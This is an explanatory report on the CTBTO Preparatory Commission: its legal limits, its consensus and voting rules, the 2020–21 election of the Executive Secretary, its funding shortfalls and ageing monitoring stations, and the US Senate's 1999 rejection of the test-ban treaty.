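The Commission's legal standing may not extend beyond the States that have signed the treaty. It buys goods and services only from those States, a rule that appears in its instructions to bidders but not in its founding documents or financial regulations. In 2012 its buyers found that a software company in a signatory State might be providing part of its round-the-clock support from a country that had not signed. The Commission's lawyers decided that a service could be treated as coming from the place of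 the company legally responsible for it. The Commission could accept the arrangement if the work done in the non-signatory country was minor and the staff there had no physical access to the Commission's computers. One reason the lawyers gave for keeping the rule was that signatory States could best recognise and protect the Commission's legal status.

According to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, non-signatory States that host stations, or are due to host them, can attend working group meetings about the network as observers but have no part in decisions.

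### Staff disputes

Because the Commission has immunity, dismissed staff generally cannot sue it in an Austrian court. It has therefore accepted the jurisdiction of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva, which hears employment disputes for the ILO and many other international organizations. After exhausting internal appeals, an employee can ask the Tribunal to annul a decision or award compensation.

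The ILO Administrative Tribunal can hear complaints against an outside organization only if the organization declares that it accepts the Tribunal's jurisdiction and the ILO's Governing Body agrees. Since the Commission's acceptance, the Tribunal has ruled on complaints against it in the same way as on complaints against permanent organizations. The Tribunal's judgments are final, so the Commission is answerable to a court in staff disputes, although no court can require the Commission's members to fulfil the rest of the 1996 resolution.

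### Provisional application, which the CTBT does not have

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows States to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating States agree to it in some other way. They then carry out the chosen provisions as if these were in force. A State can normally stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The best-known case is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governments applied provisionally for nearly half a century.

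The CTBT has no clause on provisional application, so States would have to agree separately to apply it provisionally. Advocates of the Treaty have considered this, including Johnson (2013), who discussed it as a possible fall-back in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*. Bauer and O'Reilly suggest a special conference as one way to reach such an agreement, but note that it would be difficult to find the right forum and include all the negotiating States. India's consent would be especially hard to obtain. A smaller group could probably apply the Treaty among its own members, but that would leave out some of the States whose tests matter most. None of the Article XIV conferences has adopted provisional application.

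The Commission's mandate for provisional operation differs from provisional application of the Treaty. The mandate allows the Commission to run stations and a data centre, but it does not bind anyone to the ban on explosions or give any State the right to inspect another. Provisional application of Article I would bind the participating governments not to test, even if no stations existed. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, wrote that progress on the operational side had not been matched in the Treaty's legal status (Carlson, 2019).

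Governments accepted the Preparatory Commission but not provisional application of the treaty, partly because membership in the Commission lets a State host a seismic station and pay its dues while keeping its legal freedom to test. Under provisional application, States such as China and the United States would have to commit to the test ban, which they have put off doing.

### What the Commission cannot do

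Several powers belong only to the future organization or to the States Parties:

- **Decide whether a State has complied.** The Secretariat can supply data after a suspected test, and the members can meet at short notice to discuss it. Mayhew and Höfter, in *Navigating the CTBTO*, a 2024 brief, describe such emergency meetings as consultations. They cannot end in a legal finding against a State.
- **Order an inspection.** An inspection needs the approval of at least 30 members of the Executive Council, which does not exist yet.
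- **Run the formal clarification procedure.** A State may ask another about a suspicious event through ordinary diplomacy. The Treaty's compulsory procedure also depends on the Council, as Bauer and O'Reilly note.
- **Adopt final manuals.** The Commission drafts the manuals for the monitoring technologies, the data centre and inspections. Only the first conference of States Parties can adopt them.
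- **Change the list of stations.** If experience shows that a station should be elsewhere, the Commission can recommend a change to that conference.

Inspectors normally train with a finished manual. Because of the limit on manuals, the Secretariat has instead spent decades rehearsing inspections with a draft and revising it after each exercise. This has probably improved the text, but it also lets States reopen points that they might otherwise have regarded as closed. The first conference could in principle reopen them all again.

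The Commission has few means of enforcement, even over its own members. The only penalty in the resolution is that a State loses its voting rights if it pays late, and the members may waive this if the delay was beyond the State's control.

### A lifetime tied to the first conference

Under paragraph 21, the Commission exists until the end of the first session of the Conference of the States Parties, which the Treaty requires within 30 days of entry into force. Ordinarily, the Commission would therefore close within weeks after the Treaty takes effect and pass its rights, assets and debts to the new organization under paragraph 20.

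The drafters set no end date, no periodic review and no procedure for winding up the Commission if the Treaty fails. The Commission ends only when the Treaty enters into force, so the nine Annex 2 States that have not ratified can keep it in existence by not ratifying, including those that are not members of it. This has been a great advantage for supporters, because the mandate does not expire and they never have to win a vote to renew it.

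The members could presumably end the Commission earlier by adopting another resolution. They could also withhold its funding, which would be easier. An individual State has no withdrawal clause, because membership follows from signature. A government wanting to leave would probably have to announce that it no longer intended to join the Treaty, as the United States did with the International Criminal Court in 2002. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but not its signature, so it remained a member of the Commission.

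Because the Commission's lifetime is open-ended, its members also disagree about how much to spend on "provisional" operation. Mayhew and Höfter report that some members argue the stations exist only for testing and qualification until entry into force, and that the Commission should not fully maintain them now. Others answer that neglect would cost more later and that the data is already useful. The founding text gives some support to both sides. Paragraph 5 expressly allows spending on operation and maintenance but limits provisional operation to what is "necessary", which members must interpret every time they adopt a budget. Meanwhile, the Commission's experts are planning the network's upkeep for 2026 to 2048.

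Paragraph 20 also does not cover what should happen to the assets if the new organization never comes into being. In a similar case, governments set up an interim commission in 1948 to prepare for an International Trade Organization. The US Congress never approved that organization's charter, and the interim commission's staff became the secretariat of the GATT until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s.

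## How the Commission decides and chooses its head

The Commission's members argue about how much "provisional" work is necessary mainly when they set the budget, which takes most of a year. The budget for 2026 and 2027 went through all of the Commission's organs and shows how they work together.

### From the Secretariat's draft to the plenary

The Secretariat drafts a programme and budget every two years. The draft goes first to the Advisory Group, a panel of financial and administrative experts who are nominated by governments but serve in a personal capacity. Working Group A then considers administration and money, and Working Group B considers verification. Finally, the plenary, made up of all signatories, decides.

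Mayhew and Höfter describe Working Group A as a meeting of two or three days, mainly for diplomats posted in Vienna. Working Group B lasts about ten days and brings in technical experts from abroad. Both groups aim for consensus and can only make recommendations. A government that dislikes a proposal therefore has several chances to object before it reaches the plenary.

More than 100 signatories took part when Working Group A discussed the draft budget in May 2025, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines steers critical program and budget discussions*. The main problem was that many monitoring stations were ageing. Members agreed that the network had to keep working, but many said they could not afford the large budget increase this required. The group adopted its report by consensus but left the funding problem unresolved.

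The Secretariat then produced a "final draft" and revised it twice. On Working Group A's recommendation, the last version provided for zero nominal growth, meaning the same sum as in 2025 without the inflation adjustment the Commission had traditionally made. The G77, a large bloc of developing countries, warned in its *G 77 and China statement 65th Session PrepCom* (2025) that the cuts must not harm training programmes. In the *Australian National Statement to the 65th Preparatory Commission Meeting* (2025), Australia's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna accepted the budget but regretted that it postponed any decision on how to pay for the network's long-term upkeep.

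The plenary adopted the two-year budget in November 2025, after members reached consensus partly by leaving out the most expensive question. The plenary approves the money for the first year, then returns to the budget halfway through to adjust the second. By June 2026 Working Group A had asked the Secretariat to rewrite its update for 2027, and members had not yet agreed on it.

### Consensus, and what happens without it

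The founding resolution states that the Commission should take all decisions by consensus. If an issue comes up for a vote anyway, the Chair must wait 24 hours, use the time to seek agreement and report back to the members. If that fails, the members vote. A simple majority of those present and voting decides procedural questions, and a two-thirds majority decides substantive ones. If members disagree about whether a question is procedural, it counts as substantive unless two-thirds of them decide otherwise.

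Each signatory has one vote, whether or not it has ratified the treaty. China, Israel and the United States, which have not ratified, therefore help decide how much to spend on preparing to enforce the ban. The one-vote rule made sense in November 1996, when hardly any State had ratified and the Commission needed money and station sites from all signatories. At the Article XIV conferences, by contrast, only ratifying States decide. A member of the Commission can lose its vote for late payment, as the United States did in 2007.

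The Commission very rarely votes on contested matters. PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020) describes an October 2020 vote as the first controversial decision by a two-thirds majority in the Commission's 24 years.

The likely reason is that a majority gains little by outvoting a State whose cooperation it needs. Because the Commission has few means of enforcement, a State that loses an important vote can respond by paying late or withholding data. Every member also knows it could be in the minority next time.

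A single objector has no veto because, unlike in the Conference on Disarmament, the other members could outvote it after one day. But if they are unwilling to vote, it can hold up a decision for months and perhaps win a concession. A large contributor, or a State with many stations, probably has more power to delay than a small contributor.

### The contest over the Executive Secretary, 2020 to 2021

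Consensus failed altogether in 2020, when the Commission had to choose an Executive Secretary. The first two holders of the post, Wolfgang Hoffmann and Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had each served two terms. Lassina Zerbo, a geophysicist from Burkina Faso who had joined the Secretariat in 2004 to run the International Data Centre, was due to finish his second four-year term on 31 July 2021.

In June 2020 the Commission's Chair, Faouzia Mebarki of Algeria, wrote to ask Zerbo whether he was available for another term, and he replied that he was. Some delegations suspected an attempt to avoid an open competition, according to *CTBTO Begins Leadership Selection Process* (2020) by Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington and followed the contest in its magazine.

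The rules did not forbid a third term. Russia supported one as "the most painless decision", and other delegations valued continuity during the pandemic. The United States, Britain, Japan, Germany and Australia were among those opposed, arguing that heads of international organizations should generally serve no more than two terms. The Strategist's *Choosing the next overseer of the nuclear-test-ban treaty* points out that the Treaty sets this limit for the future organization's Director-General. The limit did not bind the Commission, but it was good evidence of what the negotiators considered sensible.

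Australia nominated Robert Floyd for Executive Secretary. He headed its safeguards office, which runs the country's monitoring stations. He pointed out that no one from the Indo-Pacific had held the post.

#### Who could vote

By July 2020, 73 members had not paid their dues in full, more than usual, partly because of the pandemic. Most of the members asking for their votes back were developing countries. InDepthNews reported a perception that letting them vote would help Zerbo, because many were in Africa. The African Group wanted the Commission to make exceptions for countries that could not pay. Several governments, mostly Western, replied that this would set a bad precedent.

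The Commission suspended its June session over the dispute and resumed it in July. Members then agreed that States had to pay by 15 September to vote or nominate a candidate, with exceptions for "conditions beyond the control" of the State. The exception used the same test as the founding resolution, which left members to argue over which States met it.

They could not agree, so in October they voted on three proposals. The tallies come from *CTBTO Clears Path for Leadership Decision* (Kimball, 2020). Abstentions do not count, so the last column gives two-thirds of the yes and no votes, rounded up.

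| Proposal | States that would regain their vote | For | Against | Abstained | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Group | All 29 applicants | 35 | 42 | 12 | 52 |
| Russia | 15 | 43 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| Canada | 9 | 52 | 20 | 16 | 48 |

PassBlue gives slightly different details, with 25 applicants and a vote on 19 October rather than 12 October.

Russia's list included States that had agreed payment plans, among them Iran, which is apparently why the United States opposed it. France and Germany voted for the list, so the contest also divided the European Union. Russia's ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, called the final decision "politically motivated" but accepted that it was time to move on.

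The decision left 123 States able to vote. By December, 141 could vote because more governments had paid what they owed. InDepthNews reported that members paid dues and arrears in record numbers to take part. The dispute over the election improved the Commission's finances, at least for a while.

#### Five rounds, twice

The election ended on 18 December 2020 without a winner. Zerbo had failed to win even a simple majority. In the fifth round, 91 States voted for Floyd, 46 voted against and 3 abstained (Kimball 2021, *States Fail to Agree on CTBTO Leader*). Floyd needed 92 votes, two-thirds of the 137 cast, and fell one short. Diplomats told Kimball that resentment over the October dispute had affected the result.

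Nominations reopened, and both men stood again. The next ballot posed a new difficulty because it would fall in a new financial year, when States that had paid for 2020 might be behind again. The new Chair, Ivo Šrámek of the Czech Republic, consulted members in the first months of 2021. On 26 March they agreed by consensus that every State that had voted in December could vote again, along with new signatories and any other State that had paid its dues. This settled most of the argument about eligibility before voting started.

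Voting began on 17 May. *States Finally Settle on Next Leader for CTBTO* (Kimball, 2021) reports that Floyd won more than 60% in the early rounds, short of the two-thirds he needed. In the fifth round, on 20 May, he received 96 votes to 48, with 2 abstentions, according to figures he posted himself, which *Australian, Dr Robert Floyd, elected to lead nuclear test-ban body* (The New Daily, 2021) reproduced. That was exactly two-thirds of the 144 votes cast for or against him, so one more vote against would have left him short again.

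Members took eleven months to elect a new head under the voting rule, and a third of them could have blocked the result. The Secretariat was never without a head because Zerbo's term had not expired. If the second election had also failed, the Commission would have had about ten weeks to find a successor before his term ended.

Floyd took office on 1 August 2021. The Commission reappointed him at its November 2024 session, well before his first term ended. The CTBTO announced that his second term runs into 2029. If members keep to the two-term custom they defended in 2020, they will need a new Executive Secretary then.

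### Why the 2025 sessions overran

A plenary session normally lasts about three days. In 2025 three of them needed extra time, as the dates in CTBTO's annual report show:

| Session | First part | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| 63rd | November 2024 | 12 May 2025 |
| 64th | 24 to 26 June 2025 | 7 November 2025 |
| 65th | 10 to 12 November 2025 | 14 November 2025 |

The annual report does not give reasons for the resumed sessions, but the Commission's appointments suggest some. A Dutch ambassador began his term as Vice-Chair of Working Group A on 12 May, so the resumed 63rd session probably dealt with that post.

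The 64th session seems to have been suspended for so long mainly over the choice of external auditor, who checks the Commission's accounts. Members choose a national audit office for two years and usually renew it once. In *第64会期準備委員会ステートメント*, its statement to the June session, Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2025) mentioned "numerous candidacies" and hoped for a decision by consensus, but the session broke off without one. By 10 November the Chair had found a way for members to agree on Kenya's Auditor-General, and Australia thanked him for that and for the "formal conclusion" of the June session.

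No statement directly links the two, but the timing is consistent with a link. The new auditor's term did not begin until January 2026, so waiting did little harm. Members could have used the voting rule to try to settle the matter within a day, but they took more than four months to avoid a vote on an appointment of this size.

The 65th session opened three days after the 64th closed. The Commission had to adopt the budget before the new financial year, and it needed only one extra day.

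### Ukraine, Iran and other disputes

Wars between members have come up in meetings mostly in speeches and in discussions of appointments. In November 2025 the Executive Secretary, Robert Floyd, recommended keeping two of his directors, one of them Russian. The European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the Sixty-Fifth Session* (2025) expressed "strong disappointment" because Russia was invading Ukraine, another signatory. But the EU only took note of the recommendation, while Australia supported both reappointments as part of Floyd's mandate. The Executive Secretary appoints senior staff, which probably helps keep such disputes from stopping the Secretariat's work.

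In June 2026 the EU again condemned the invasion, and also Russia's military cooperation with North Korea, the only country to have tested nuclear weapons this century. In both statements it asked for a "concise and factual" report of the session, which would give members fewer political sentences to dispute.

Iran used the same session to condemn the attacks that the United States and Israel, both fellow members, had launched against it on 28 February. Regional tensions may also explain why the Middle East and South Asia group, which includes both Iran and Israel, has repeatedly failed to nominate a Vice-Chair, leaving the post empty. The EU complained about the vacancy in its statement at the 60th session of the Preparatory Commission (2023) and again in its statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session (2026).

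Iran also challenged the scope of the Commission's work. Its Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna argued in *Iran Statment before 66th CTBTO PrepCom* (2026) that the Secretariat must remain provisional and must not act as though the Treaty already applied. Otherwise, Iran warned, some nuclear powers might see less reason to ratify. Iran has not ratified either, so it could remove one of the obstacles to entry into force itself. But its objection is close to the argument of members who want to spend less on the stations, and the consensus rule lets Iran press the point whenever members discuss the budget.

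## Paying for a treaty body without a treaty in force

When members adopt a budget, they decide what each of them owes. The Commission must then collect the money from nearly 190 governments, though the Treaty does not yet bind any of them. In 2025 it collected about 84% of the year's dues, down from roughly 95% the year before, while its older monitoring stations needed replacing.

### How members share the cost

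Under paragraph 5 of CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission* (1996), all signatories pay for the Commission every year, whether or not they have ratified. China, Egypt and Israel have not ratified, but they paid their 2025 bills in full. Each State's share comes from the UN scale of assessments, which UN members use to divide the UN's own budget. The scale is based mainly on national income, with discounts for poorer and heavily indebted countries. For 2025 to 2027, the United States pays the maximum of 22%, China about 20%, Japan about 7% and Germany a little under 6%. The minimum is 0.001%.

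The Commission has to adjust the UN scale because its membership differs from the UN's. India and Pakistan belong to the UN but have not signed the Treaty, while the Holy See, the Cook Islands and Niue have signed but are not UN members. Each State pays *u* divided by *S*, where *u* is its percentage on the UN scale and *S* is the sum of all signatories' percentages. If non-signatories accounted for 3% of the UN scale, a State that pays 10% at the UN would pay 10/97, or 10.3%, to the Commission. The resolution also requires an adjustment for the date of signature, so that a State joining late in a year need not pay for the full year. The Secretariat was making this calculation by September 1997, within a year of the Commission's creation, in CTBTO's *1998 scale of assessments for contributions of States Signatories* (1997).

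For most members the bill is tiny. A State on the UN minimum owed about $1,400 for 2025.

A member can also cover part of its contribution with work instead of cash. Under the "reduced assessments" procedure in CTBTO's *Financial Regulations and Rules of the Preparatory Commission* (2022), a State carries out agreed work itself and claims a reduction in a later bill. It must meet conditions before the work starts and report while it continues. The arrangement suits governments that prefer to spend the money on their own institutes.

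### Late payment and the loss of the vote

A State that has not paid its bill in full within 365 days of receiving it loses its vote in the Commission until it does, even if it has paid nine-tenths of the amount. This is stricter than the UN Charter, under which a member loses its vote in the General Assembly only when it owes at least two years' dues. The Commission's members can restore the vote if they accept that the cause was beyond the State's control, an exception they fought over in 2020.

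A government can be almost a year late in paying before it is penalized. Even then, it keeps its seat and its access to the monitoring data, as The Washington Times (2007) reported when the United States lost its vote that May. Cutting off the data would be a stronger sanction but probably a foolish one, because the Commission wants governments to rely on its measurements and needs many governments to host its stations.

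Losing its vote matters little to a State in an ordinary year but far more in a year like 2020, when the members had to elect a new Executive Secretary.

A duty to pay can be legally binding without being enforceable. The Commission's lawyers consider the resolution binding, and the vote-loss clause supports their view because it refers to members' "financial obligations". The EU has taken this view for years. Its diplomatic service, the EEAS, urged States in *EU Statement at 59th session of the CTBTO Preparatory Commission* (2022) to honour their "legal obligation to pay", and the EU used similar words in November 2025. Global Affairs Canada's *Grants and Contributions* takes a similar line, listing Canada's 2024 dues as a way of fulfilling its "financial obligations". But these governments pay, so their wording shows little about how a government in arrears sees the matter.

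Enforcement is weaker. State immunity would probably protect a member if the Commission sued it in a national court, and the Commission has no power to expel members. Apart from suspending a member's vote, it can only publish a list of who has paid and ask the others to pay.

Having a treaty in force does not seem to prevent unpaid dues. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects its dues under a treaty that took effect in 1997. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW's head told member States that about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, was unpaid, and that she had asked all divisions to pause operational work from 1 December. The UN itself ended 2025 with record arrears of $1.57 billion and its lowest collections in seven years, a senior official told the General Assembly (United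 Nations, 2026). The Commission's trouble in 2025 was part of this wider problem, and the Commission's unusual legal basis is probably not the main cause.

### The budget from 1997 to 2026

The members took up their first budget in March 1997. Early spending went largely into building, which is hard to fit into annual budgets. A host government may take years to approve a site, so money voted for a station in one year may not be needed until a later one. The Commission therefore keeps a Capital Investment Fund, from which it can spend over several years. The fund existed by November 1998, when the Secretariat asked members in *The capital investment fund* (CTBTO, 1998) to let it carry the year's remaining cash forward. The fund now has one part for installing stations and another for sustaining them.

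The annual budget was about $100 million by 2007, The Washington Times reported. For 2012 the members adopted a budget of $117.4 million, which Scoop (2011) described as slightly below zero real growth "for yet another year". The Commission usually followed a policy of zero real growth, meaning the budget rose only in line with prices, until the freeze for 2026.

| Year | Budget | In dollars, at the Commission's rate |
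|---|---|---|
| 2007 | | about $100 million |
| 2012 | | $117.4 million |
| 2025 | $81.5 million and €57.8 million | $139.3 million |
| 2026 | $80.6 million and €58.7 million | $139.3 million |

The total rose by about 19% between 2012 and 2025, while US consumer prices rose by about 40%. That suggests a cut in real terms, though the comparison is rough because the dollar totals depend on the exchange rate.

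The Commission splits its budget between dollars and euros because it spends in both. If it billed its members only in dollars and the euro then gained 10%, the euro costs in the 2025 budget would take almost $6 million more to cover, and the Secretariat would have to cut spending to find the money. Billing members partly in euros passes that risk to them.

The published total of $139.3 million uses a fixed budget rate of one euro to one dollar. The euro was worth more than that for most of 2025, so the actual cost in dollars was higher. The 2026 freeze also holds only at the budget rate, because members moved $880,000 from the dollar part to the euro part and kept the total the same to the nearest hundred dollars.

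Actual spending in 2025 was higher, at $158 million, according to CTBTO's annual report. That included $23.5 million from the Capital Investment Fund, $11.9 million from other multiyear funds, and part of an earlier cash surplus.

### How much went unpaid in 2025

By 31 December 2025 the Commission had received 84.3% of the year's dollar dues and 83.5% of the euro dues. A year earlier the figures had been 95.4% and 93.4%. If the assessments equalled the budget, the gap works out as follows:

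| | Dollar part | Euro part | Together, at €1 = $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget | $81.5 million | €57.8 million | $139.3 million |
| Share unpaid | 15.7% | 16.5% | 16.0% |
| Amount unpaid | $12.8 million | €9.5 million | $22.3 million |

The actual assessments were probably a little lower, because the financial rules provide for deducting expected miscellaneous income before states are billed, but the order of magnitude should still be right. The gap would have been about $7.6 million at the 2024 collection rates, so it almost tripled in a year.

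The gap of 16 per cent of the budget is about equal to the combined shares of Japan, Germany and Britain, and smaller than the share of either the United States or China. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) lists 104 States that had paid in full by the end of the year and 20 that had paid in part, which leaves 63 that had paid nothing. Most of those 63 owe very little, so their number is a misleading measure of the gap. China, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Canada and Russia had all paid in full, while the United States had paid only in part. No other State that had not paid in full owes anything close to $22 million, so the United States must account for most of the gap.

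A shortfall on this scale is hard to cover. The Secretariat can draw on its Working Capital Fund, a reserve that members pay into, and hope that late payments refill it. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that 91 States had paid that year's bill in full by 21 June 2026, and another 28, including China and Russia, had paid in part. A part payment in June does not necessarily mean that a government will fail to pay the rest, because it may be paying in instalments.

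At a Working Group A meeting in May 2026, the EU noted that the collection of dues had improved slightly since December and asked the Secretariat for contingency plans in case dues stayed unpaid (EEAS, *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session*, 2026). A month later it asked the full Commission to hear how the Secretariat planned to deal with "the current financial situation".

### Voluntary contributions

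Members can give money, equipment or staff on top of their dues. The EU is a regular donor, although it is not a signatory. It has given more than €36 million since 2006 through decisions by its Council. The ninth decision, in September 2023, provided €6.28 million, according to EEAS's *EU Statement at 61st session of the CTBTO Preparatory Commission* (2023).

EU funding has averaged about €1.8 million a year over twenty years, a little over 1% of the Commission's budget. The 2025 gap alone equaled about twelve years of EU funding at that rate.

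Voluntary money works well for costs the regular budget does not cover. The best example is the upkeep of auxiliary seismic stations, which send data only when the data centre requests it. Host States must pay to run and repair these stations, and many hosts are developing countries with stations in remote places. In 2025 Italy and the EU paid for work at auxiliary stations in Indonesia that restored the data link from two of them to Vienna, according to CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025). Indonesia's tsunami warning system uses the same data.

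Other gifts came in kind. France lent a new detector for radioactive xenon, a gas that can escape from an underground nuclear test. The Secretariat uses the detector to train station operators. Norway's NORSAR donated software that shows when a station is performing badly. Canada offered gamma-ray imagers for the inspection exercise in Namibia, and China supports a research fellowship for young people. Australia, France, South Korea and Russia sent experts or junior staff. Japan has paid for mobile xenon detectors in the past, but CTBTO's annual report does not list it among the thirteen donor States for 2025.

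The drawback of gifts is that the donor chooses the purpose. A government may be more willing to put its name to a training course than to replace a power supply on a remote island. A gift also ends with the project it funds, though stations need money every year. Managing each gift costs the Secretariat money too, so it charges 7% on cash contributions above $10,000, according to CTBTO's *Donor Resources*.

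### Replacing stations built for an earlier date

In 1996 nobody planned for the Commission to last long enough to wear out its equipment. If the Treaty had entered into force in its first few years, the permanent organization would have paid for renewal out of its members' dues. Accordingly, paragraph 5 of the founding resolution lists maintenance and the capital investment needed "to establish" the network among the allowed costs, but not the network's replacement. Members who think full renewal should wait until the Treaty enters into force can point to that omission.

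The Commission added existing national stations to its network, which helped it start early but left it with older facilities that, according to Mayhew and Höfter, no longer meet current standards. The Secretariat has managed so far by extending the life of major equipment, but in its annual report it now describes running equipment past its useful life as "not viable".

If a station's main equipment lasted 20 years on average, a network of 321 stations would need about 16 replacements every year, indefinitely. A budget that only keeps pace with inflation has no obvious room for this unless money once spent on building stations is moved to renewing them. Some repairs are also very large. In 2025 the Secretariat signed a contract to repair the northern part of HA8, a listening station in the Indian Ocean. The job involved studying the market for undersea cables and the ships that lay them.

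In 2023 the Secretariat proposed a two-stage plan. The first stage covered urgent needs in 2024 and 2025. For the second, the Secretariat gave members detailed options and costings during 2025, including options for the auxiliary stations that host States are supposed to maintain. In November 2023 the EU expected talks on "re-basing" the budget from 2026, which would raise the level from which later budgets start, but two years later the members froze the budget.

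The freeze is a cut in real terms. At 3% inflation, $139.3 million buys about $4 million less in 2026 than in 2025, and about $8 million less in 2027 if members do not raise the budget. Much of the budget goes on salaries, which the Commission cannot easily hold down because they follow the UN's common system, so it is easier to postpone buying equipment.

To lessen the impact, members gave up $12.4 million of a $26.1 million cash surplus from 2022 and 2023. The surplus was money they had paid in that the Commission had not spent when it closed the accounts, and it would normally be credited against their later bills. Of the $12.4 million, $9.9 million went to sustaining the monitoring network and $2.3 million to training and equipment for member States.

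The $9.9 million is useful, but it equals only about five months of the Capital Investment Fund's 2025 spending. The surplus came from years in which the Commission collected more than 90% of its dues, and a year with 84% collected is unlikely to produce as large a surplus.

The EU accepted the frozen budget in November 2025 and agreed with the Executive Secretary that the freeze would "not be without consequences" for the stations. By May 2026 it was warning of growing "technical debt", the backlog of overdue replacements and upgrades that makes later repairs harder and riskier. It backed the Secretariat's proposals for the 2027 budget in May and again after a revision in July.

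The EU's most recent statement, EEAS's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-seventh session* (2026), also suggests where savings might fall. In August the EU told the technical working group that it was open to discussing efficiencies in every part of the verification system while keeping the monitoring network the priority. It wanted members to review inspection work after the Namibia exercise, "in a general context requiring potential savings". Inspections cannot take place until the Treaty enters into force, so they are the easiest part of the system to delay.

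## The United States: a rejected treaty and continued funding

The United States, which accounts for most of the 2025 funding shortfall, was the first State to sign the Treaty, but its Senate rejected the Treaty three years later. Presidents who opposed ratification have still given the Commission tens of millions of dollars, and none has withdrawn the signature that makes the country a member.

### The Senate vote of 13 October 1999

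Under the US Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve it. Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until the Senate had dealt with two other agreements he wanted to defeat, on missile defence and climate change. The Treaty sat in his committee for two years.

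In the summer of 1999 Democratic senators began to press publicly for hearings and a vote. At the end of September the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, unexpectedly offered them a vote within about two weeks. Democrats accepted, although they had 45 seats and would need at least 22 Republicans. Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, had spent months quietly counting opponents and knew the Treaty would fail.

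Committees held their hearings over just a few days in early October, and the full Senate debated the Treaty on three days. By then the Treaty's supporters could see they were losing. Clinton wrote to Lott asking him to postpone the vote, and 62 senators signed a letter asking for the same. But changing the agreed schedule required unanimous consent, and a handful of Republicans refused.

On 13 October the Senate rejected the Treaty by 48 votes to 51, with one senator answering "present". It needed 67 votes. Four Republicans voted in favour. Since 62 senators had wanted to wait, some who voted no evidently did not want to defeat the Treaty that week, but a longer debate is unlikely to have won the 19 more votes it needed.

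### The two objections

Opponents argued first that other countries could cheat. In 1999 the Commission had barely begun to build its network. Ten days before the vote, *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA could not monitor very small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure that Russia was complying. Opponents also pointed to decoupling, in which a State sets off a bomb in a large underground cavity. The gas expands before it presses on the rock, so the seismic signal is much weaker. An American experiment in 1966 weakened the signal by a factor of about 70, which would make a 1-kiloton explosion look like one of about 14 tons.

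They also doubted that the United States could keep its own arsenal reliable. It had not tested since 1992, and warheads deteriorate as their plutonium changes and their explosives and plastics degrade. Replacement parts never match the originals exactly. The Energy Department planned to maintain the arsenal through stockpile stewardship, a programme in which scientists take warheads apart to inspect them, carry out subcritical tests and simulate explosions on supercomputers. Much of the equipment did not exist yet. The directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators that they trusted the existing arsenal but could not promise that the programme would work in the long run. Six former defence secretaries, including Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, wrote to oppose the Treaty.

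The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the Treaty, partly because Clinton had attached a safeguard. If the government could no longer certify an essential type of warhead without testing, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the Treaty and test. Opponents thought no president would dare to do so.

### What the National Academy of Sciences found

After the vote, the Clinton administration asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical questions. Its committee, which included two former directors of weapons laboratories, published *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* in 2002. A second committee reexamined the subject in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty: Technical Issues for the United States* (2012).

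The 2002 committee concluded that the finished network would reliably detect explosions in hard rock down to about 0.1 kiloton across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America, if the tester did not try to hide them. With decoupling, a State could not be confident of hiding anything above 1 or 2 kilotons. The committee judged that Russia and China, with their long testing experience, could gain something from very small tests, but that secret tests below that limit would threaten the United States less than open testing by everyone without a ban.

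By 2012 the Commission had built most of the network. The network had already detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, which probably had a yield below 1 kiloton. The second committee found that the network could detect ordinary underground explosions well below 1 kiloton nearly everywhere, and that American intelligence systems could do better. It thought Russia and China were unlikely to be able to field new kinds of strategic warhead without several tests of more than a kiloton, which others would probably notice.

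Both committees found that the United States could maintain its existing warheads without nuclear explosions if it kept funding the work and retained the skilled people. The 2012 committee added that stockpile stewardship had gone better than the earlier committee expected.

These findings weakened the objections of 1999 but did not remove them. The Academy's confidence in the arsenal depended on funding that Congress must approve every year. Supporters of the Treaty also accept that a state could still cheat with very small tests. In a speech published as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball acknowledged that the network might miss very small explosions or be unable to tell a small blast from an earthquake or a chemical explosion. In early 2026, the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear test in June 2020. Kimball describes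 the seismic data from that day as inconclusive.

An inspection could help to settle a case like that, but only once the Treaty is in force. Opponents of the Treaty therefore help to preserve the weakness in verification that they cite. They can reply that inspections would not help much, since the Executive Council might refuse to approve one and a very small test leaves little evidence. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the US nuclear weapons programme, suggested that the United States, Russia and China could get round the problem by using radiation detectors to monitor each other's subcritical experiments. According to the Arms Control Association, campaigners had proposed similar measures at the 2005 Article XIV conference, where some governments called them premature.

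### Why the Senate never voted again

After the 1999 vote, the Treaty went back to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, where it remains, so a president would not have to submit it again. The obstacle is getting 67 senators to vote for it.

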